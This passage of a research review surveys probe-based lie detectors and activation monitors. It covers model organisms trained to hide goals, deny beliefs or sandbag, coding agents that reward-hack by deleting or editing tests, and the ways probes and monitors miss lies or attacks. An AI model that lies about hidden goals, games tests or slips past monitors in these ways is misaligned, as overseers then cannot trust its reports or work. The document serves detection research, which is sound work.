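Another remedy is to give the probe fewer numbers to learn from. When each activation has thousands of entries and there are only a few hundred examples, many directions fit the training data, and most of them rely on peculiarities of the dataset. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* uses role-play to reduce the numbers. The model plays eight deceptive characters (such as a spin doctor), seven honest ones (such as a whistleblower) and the default assistant. The researchers find the principal components of the characters' average activations, as in Lu and colleagues' map of characters. They then reduce every answer in a deception dataset to its readings along the first three components and train a probe on those three numbers.

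In Llama 3.2-3B, this change improved transfer between most pairs of datasets. It sometimes made a probe worse on the dataset it was trained on, as one would expect if the probe could no longer use some shortcuts.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the useful dimensions in the training data. They trained probes on role-play in Llama-3.1-8B and kept the first 100 principal components. By trying components one at a time and checking the results on labelled examples from the target dataset, they found sets of 8 to 15 that raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on reports about insider trading and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations.

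In practice, nobody has labels for undetected lies. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model read the examples at both ends of each component and rate how widely the contrast between them was likely to apply. The 19 components with the top rating raised the AUROC to 0.881 on insider trading, 78% of the possible gain, but only to 0.662 on sandbagging, 25% of the possible gain. These results come from one model and one training dataset.

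### The same denial, true and false

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found a separate weakness in role-play directions using Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers. In one of its datasets, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question although they have shown elsewhere that they know it. Nearly all the lies are denials, while most of the honest answers are not. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations, and some random directions score even higher.

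Al Zami and colleagues added characters who pretend not to know things, along with honest counterparts. In three of four models, the resulting persona direction transferred better across the whole benchmark than probes trained on a single dataset. In Llama-3.3-70B, its average AUROC was 0.916, compared with 0.732 for the probes. But a direction computed from the new characters alone flagged 88% of the lies about hazardous knowledge and 95% of the honest denials, so it mostly detected the words "I do not know".

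They then built a knowledge direction from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denial after each question and took the mean difference between the two groups as the direction. To test it, they compared lies with honest denials only when the wording was the same or nearly the same.

| Model | Upper end of the range for random directions | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction |
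|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| Mistral | 0.755 | 0.784 | 0.840 |
| Qwen | 0.584 | 0.550 | 0.602 |
| Gemma | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.585 |

The knowledge direction did better than the random directions in three models, though only narrowly in Qwen, and the Gemma test had just 34 lies. The questions still differed even though the reply was held fixed. A classifier given only the text could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect the type of question.

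Adding the two directions together did not solve the problem of false alarms. At thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors compared caught half of the lies on any model. In a public lie-detection competition, the combined detector would have placed 16th of 30 with an average AUROC of 0.657, while an ordinary supervised probe would have placed fifth with 0.784. The leading entries used active methods, such as asking the suspect model to judge its own transcript.

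### Checking what the model believes

All of these tests depend on correct labels, which are hard to establish for lies. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or have learned the response as a reflex. Cooney's team surveyed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If a probe detects no lie in such a model, it may be correct.

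Asking the model directly is also unreliable. Llama-3.3-70B, the basis for many of these model organisms, wrongly confessed to hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions without any training to behave that way. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5% of them.

The team therefore trained 13 new model organisms, covering seven hidden behaviours in two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. They wrote a prompt describing each behaviour, collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions under that prompt, and had another model lightly edit them. They then trained the Qwen model on the edited responses without the prompt. One organism believes that the user is a woman. When asked directly, it reasons that it knows the user's gender and should deny knowing it, then answers that it has no such information.

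The researchers kept only lies where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. Since they had also trained the models on that reasoning, they checked whether the belief affected unfamiliar tasks. For example, when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, the model used feminine forms for the speaker. The gender organisms based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the trained belief in 78% of such cases, compared with 49% for an earlier organism. Organisms trained to underperform in mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

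This approach is partly circular, as Cooney's team acknowledges. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so the tests can include only lies that some method can expose.

### Prompted lies and trained liars

Cooney's team compared four detectors:

- the instruction probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues
- a new probe that reads the activation where the model answers "yes" or "no" to the question whether it has just lied
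- a classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and uses the probabilities of the model's answers
- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning but not its system prompt

They first tested the detectors on lies that a prompt had instructed the model to tell, using trivia questions it could answer correctly. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to be more accurate on more capable models. The correlations between accuracy and a general index of capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

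For the judge, some of this trend may reflect how much reasoning it could read. On Llama-3.3-70B and three older Gemma models, which do not write out separate reasoning, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it passed) was only 0.52 to 0.60. The instruction probe scored 0.74 to 0.84 on the same four models.

On the trained liars, the three detectors that do not read the reasoning did much worse. The table gives medians.

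| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC was 0.75, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time. Much of the loss therefore came from a threshold that no longer suited the data.

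The instruction probe performed at chance even when the team only prompted an ordinary Qwen model to hide the user's gender, so its failure on this kind of lie did not depend on training the model to lie. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that the training did weaken that probe.

The judge scored 0.82 on the trained liars, but the comparison favoured it because the team had selected lies whose reasoning revealed the model's belief, and the judge read that reasoning. Lies would be much harder for the judge to detect if the model also hid its intentions in its reasoning. None of the organisms had learned to evade a detector, so the probes' results may also be inflated.

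### A larger training set

A few months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reported far better results on seven hidden behaviours from the same collection. Their group, FAR.AI, assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In nearly all of them, a reader can recognise the falsehood from the conversation or from common knowledge, so the labels do not depend on the model being studied. Many of the transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply.

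They trained several kinds of probe on six layers at once. The simplest averages the scores of linear probes at different layers, and the most complex, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines information across layers and tokens. At test time they asked the model whether it had responded truthfully, inserted "Yes" and "No" in turn, and took the difference between the probe's two scores. Subtracting the scores cancels out anything in the conversation that raises both equally.

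Three of their tests involved lies that a reader could not identify from the conversation alone, or could identify only with outside knowledge:

- Models changed an answer because of a hint, although they had given a different answer ten times out of ten without it. The axial probe was close to perfect on most models, and the probes that combine information across tokens consistently beat the linear ones.
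- Models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions. All the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. False answers to such questions may share official phrases, so this is weaker evidence that the probes read beliefs.
- Model organisms denied having a hidden goal that they did have, or truthfully denied one that they did not. On five of eight organisms the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hide the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that underperforms in mathematics.

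Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the mathematics organism may not believe it has the goal when it denies having it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. This supports their explanation, but it also shows that lie detectors are hard to score, because a low score can mean that the model was not lying. Testing a detector therefore requires evidence about the model's beliefs that does not come from the probe.

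### Why the two studies differ

The results seem to conflict partly because the papers use different measures. Cooney's figures of 0.50 to 0.65 depend on a threshold set with ordinary conversations, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues mainly report AUROCs. It is fairer to compare AUROCs, which are 0.75 for Cooney's two probes and a median of 0.908 for the axial probe. The difference is still large, though the median includes one additional organism and leaves out the Qwen 3.5 versions.

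The larger training set may explain some of it, since the probes kept getting better at detecting sabotage by coding agents up to about 153,000 examples. But on the hidden-goal test, a much simpler baseline did about as well as the axial probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", which produced a median AUROC of 0.913. On these organisms, asking a direct question and comparing both possible replies may have mattered as much as the probe. The probe had a clearer advantage on some of the smaller models in the test with hints.

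The results are compatible, since Cooney's team showed that the detectors they tried did not transfer well to models trained to lie, and Hollinsworth and colleagues showed that better detectors can. Hollinsworth's team got its best results with a small network that reads many activations, so they are weak evidence about whether a single direction would be enough. They also fall short of the standard that Cooney's team set for a strong safety argument, such as being at least 95% sure that a model does not believe it has a particular goal.

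One of the eight organisms shows why that standard is hard to meet. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained this model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with free users. When the model denied having this goal to an enterprise customer, the probe had an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of the lies with 2% false alarms. The probe caught only 2% of the same denials to free users, so an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would have missed almost all of them. The researchers suggest that the character the model plays for free users may not, in a sense, believe that it has the goal.

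## Cheating on tasks and harmful requests: probes used as monitors

A probe used to catch misuse has to flag the right conversations in deployment, with little compute and few false alarms. It also has to be worth using alongside the obvious alternative, a second language model that reads the text. A company can use such a probe without knowing whether harm lies along one direction, or whether the model relies on that direction.

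Monitoring a model by reading its text may be getting less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes monitoring activations. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

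### Cost and false alarms

Probes add little computation because they use activations the model has to compute anyway. A linear probe on an activation with 4,096 entries needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, so the probe adds about one part in two million. Having a second model of similar ability read everything could double the computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of that of a language model doing the same job.

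False alarms are a harder problem, because most traffic is harmless. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is bad, and a probe catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, 100 are bad and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 106 is correct. The table shows how this fraction changes with the share of bad conversations and the false-alarm rate, if the probe always catches 95% of the bad ones.

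| Share of bad conversations | False alarm rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 106 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 2 | 1% | 99 in 100 |

Catching every bad conversation instead of 95% would only improve the top row to 1 in 101. When bad cases are rare, the share of flagged conversations that are actually bad depends mostly on the false alarm rate. The AUROC can't show this because it doesn't depend on how common bad cases are.

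### Cheating on coding tasks

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by cheating, for example by deleting the test that exposes a bug. It can be so common in training that the bottom row of the table applies. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents. The paper's examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory, so the high rates may partly reflect a broad definition.

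Goodfire computed a mean-difference direction from simple synthetic examples of code, then looked for the internet texts with the highest readings to find out what the direction represented. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described an AI system that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, and cheated by hiding information in the maps. These texts are about cheating but are not code, which suggests that the direction doesn't just detect some quirk of the training examples. However, the highest readings alone don't show how often unrelated texts have fairly high ones.

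Goodfire says its probes catch cheating missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning, and that the probes generalize well beyond their training data. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes talks between Goodfire and OpenAI's leaders.

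In an academic study, *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems. The model had up to three turns per problem, and in one version of the task it could edit the tests as well as its solution. The prompts permitted cheating, because without permission the model cheated in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. Honest and dishonest attempts followed the same prompts, so a probe could not tell them apart by detecting an instruction in the prompt, as some deception probes may do.

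Another language model, GPT-5.4, labelled most of the attempts after seeing the files and the test results. A human check of 305 labels agreed with 97% of them. Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of labelling:

- by behaviour, so that any attempt to cheat counts
- by success, so that cheating counts only if the solution passes the visible tests and fails a hidden set

Whether a probe was trained on behaviour or on success mattered a great deal when the model could edit the tests. Two probes trained on behaviour detected attempts to cheat with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.98, while the same two designs trained on success scored 0.30 and 0.65. In the success training data, an attempt that deletes one test and then fails another is labelled honest, so the probe learns to ignore most cheating. The gap was much smaller when the model could not edit the tests.

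Jiang and colleagues compared monitors by computing the AUROC separately for each problem and averaging the results. A probe therefore can't score well just by detecting which problems are easy to cheat on.

| Monitor | Added time | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies in the final files | 0.8 ms | 0.953 |
| 22 simple features of the final files | 1.2 ms | 0.985 |
| Probe on activations from writing the code | 3.2 ms | 0.987 |
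| Several such probes plus the 22 features | 8.4 ms | 0.997 |
| Probe on an extra question about honesty | 30.8 ms | 0.993 |
| Qwen3-8B asked to judge the attempt | 35.7 ms | 0.785 |

The probe in the third row takes a weighted sum of each token's activations from two layers and averages the eight highest results. It was barely better than the 22 features, which record things like changes to the tests. Those features partly overlap with the evidence given to the labelling model, which may inflate their score. Combining the probe with the features worked better than using either alone, and caught 99% of the cheating with 1% false alarms. The probe can also run before the code is complete, and its AUROC was 0.949 three quarters of the way through the final turn.

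Simple checks have done well elsewhere too. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a LessWrong post about a small model and a toy task, found that probes detected cheating almost perfectly, but checking the output worked just as well. *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.96 for the best language-model monitor of reward hacking. Showing monitors the agent's written reasoning made little difference, probably because this kind of cheating is visible in the code. Probes should be more useful for misbehaviour that isn't visible in the output.

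The probes transferred unevenly to new kinds of cheating. When Jiang and colleagues left one kind out of the training data, their probes still detected dishonest solutions with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.76 to 0.82 on tampering with tests. In a new programming environment, the probe from the table fell to 0.634, while one that combined tokens differently reached 0.917. They had preferred the first probe because it did better in cross-validation on the original data, but those results did not predict which probe would do better in the new environment.

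*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* argues that activations alone are not enough for monitoring agents that act in an environment, and that a monitor should also use information about the situation in which the agent is choosing. In its tests, tendencies learned from training on reward hacks carried over into an agent's actions especially when the environment offered a way to game the score.

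### Long inputs

A monitor has to combine a probe's per-token readings into one decision per conversation, and how it combines them can matter more than the probe's direction. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens, mostly ordinary code.

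Averaging can miss a short lie in a long answer, and it does far worse on inputs of this length. Suppose a harmful request is 200 tokens long with readings of 5, and all other tokens have readings of −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.2, which is above a threshold of 0. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt.

Taking the highest reading avoids this but causes false alarms. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, and the tokens are independent, a harmless input of 900,000 tokens will set off the probe 59% of the time.

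An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. It computes two numbers for each token *j*, a relevance *a*ⱼ and a reading *s*ⱼ, and combines them as

score = Σ e^(*a*ⱼ) *s*ⱼ / Σ e^(*a*ⱼ)

If the 200 harmful tokens have a relevance of 5 and the others have 0, the harmful tokens get 97% of the weight in the short prompt but only 3% in the long one. Because this is still an average, enough irrelevant tokens can outweigh the relevant ones.

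The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes this weighted average within every window of 10 neighbouring tokens and takes the highest result. A short request can then stand out however long the input is, but a single stray token has less influence. The moving average in the table weights the current token's reading and the previous running score equally, and the monitor uses the highest value this average reaches. The separate-maximum probe computes several readings per token, takes the highest value of each reading across the tokens, and adds these values up.

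| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Separate-maximum probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention probe, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
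| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The top two rows use the same direction. Changing how the monitor combined its readings, and adjusting the threshold to match, reduced missed long attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%, so the direction evidently already contained the information needed to detect them. However, the second version also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. Training directly on long inputs also solved the problem, but was 22 times as expensive.

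The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units, then uses ten sets of relevance and reading weights, so it no longer reads a single direction. It is less clear that this complexity was necessary. On a set of public datasets, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.944 and the team's best designs reached 0.975. The team suspects that its linear probe did worse because the training settings had been tuned for much larger probes. The same problem may affect the linear rows in the table. The probe of Jiang and colleagues also suggests that a simpler design can work, since it applies one set of weights to every token, though its inputs were at most a few turns of code.

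### Sharing the work with a larger model

Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The selected probe still flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, and the probe caught 91.4% of attacks as it did in the test with short attacks, about one flag in 78 would be correct. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, about one flag in 34 would be correct.

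The probe and the larger model can share the work by using two thresholds:

1. If the probe's score is below the lower threshold, the monitor lets the prompt through.
2. If the score is above the upper threshold, the monitor flags the prompt.
3. If the score is in between, the larger model reads the prompt and decides.

With Flash as the larger model, this arrangement had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, while Flash processed only a small share of the prompts (the paper gives 8% in one place and about 3% in another). One version beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The confidence intervals mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The combination can be more accurate because the two monitors make different mistakes.

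This work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. They are one of several layers of defence, because Kramár and colleagues found that every monitor missed some of the attacks written to get past safeguards. In the hardest of these tests, the selected probe missed 42% of the attacks and Flash missed 21%.

### Detecting wording instead of harm

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes for harmful requests mostly learn how the requests in a dataset are written. They trained probes on one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless ones, using seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-back examples from the same datasets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, two other collections of harmful requests.

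A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually over 95% accurate on the original datasets, so the probes' high scores there did not require any understanding of harm. To test this more directly, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions to remove the typical phrasing too. The table shows the results for AdvBench.

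| Model | Accuracy on original data | Harmless versions flagged | Paraphrased versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The harmful content was gone from both versions, so the difference between the last two columns must come from the phrasing. Alarming words also affected the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

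There is strong evidence that these probes rely on shortcuts, but it doesn't show that all probes for harmful requests must. In the training data, harm and a certain way of phrasing requests nearly always occurred together, so we don't know what probes would learn from more varied examples. The harmless versions were also sometimes odd, because GPT-4o had instructions to choose similar-sounding words, for example by changing "launder money" to "launder clothes". Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, which may explain some of the misses on new datasets.

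A shortcut makes a monitor worse only where it fails on real traffic. A probe that just detects alarming words would flag harmless requests, because security professionals and students use those words too. Kramár and colleagues therefore included harmless cybersecurity questions in their training data. Their selected probe flagged 6.7% of new questions of this kind, nearly ten times its rate for ordinary prompts but less than half of Flash's 14.1%.

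When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether requests were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time, even on the datasets where the probes had failed. This suggests that probes might work better if they read the activations after the model is asked such a question. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026), who work at the security company Zenity, followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify it, and read the activation at the end of the instruction. The monitor then discards the instruction, so it doesn't affect the model's reply. They used 13 datasets and always tested on one that they had left out of training.

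The instruction to label the message "malicious" or "benign" raised the average AUROC by 0.038 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.032 in Gemma 4 12B. In Qwen 3.5 9B, where the AUROC was already close to its maximum, it rose by only 0.006. In Llama, the AUROC on HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

Asking the model to label the message "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, worked about as well in all three models. Adding an unrelated sentence made no difference for Llama but helped Gemma somewhat. The request to classify therefore seems to matter more than the mention of harm, and David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself. However, naming the real categories helped the probe catch more attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%, a setting closer to how a company would use the probe.
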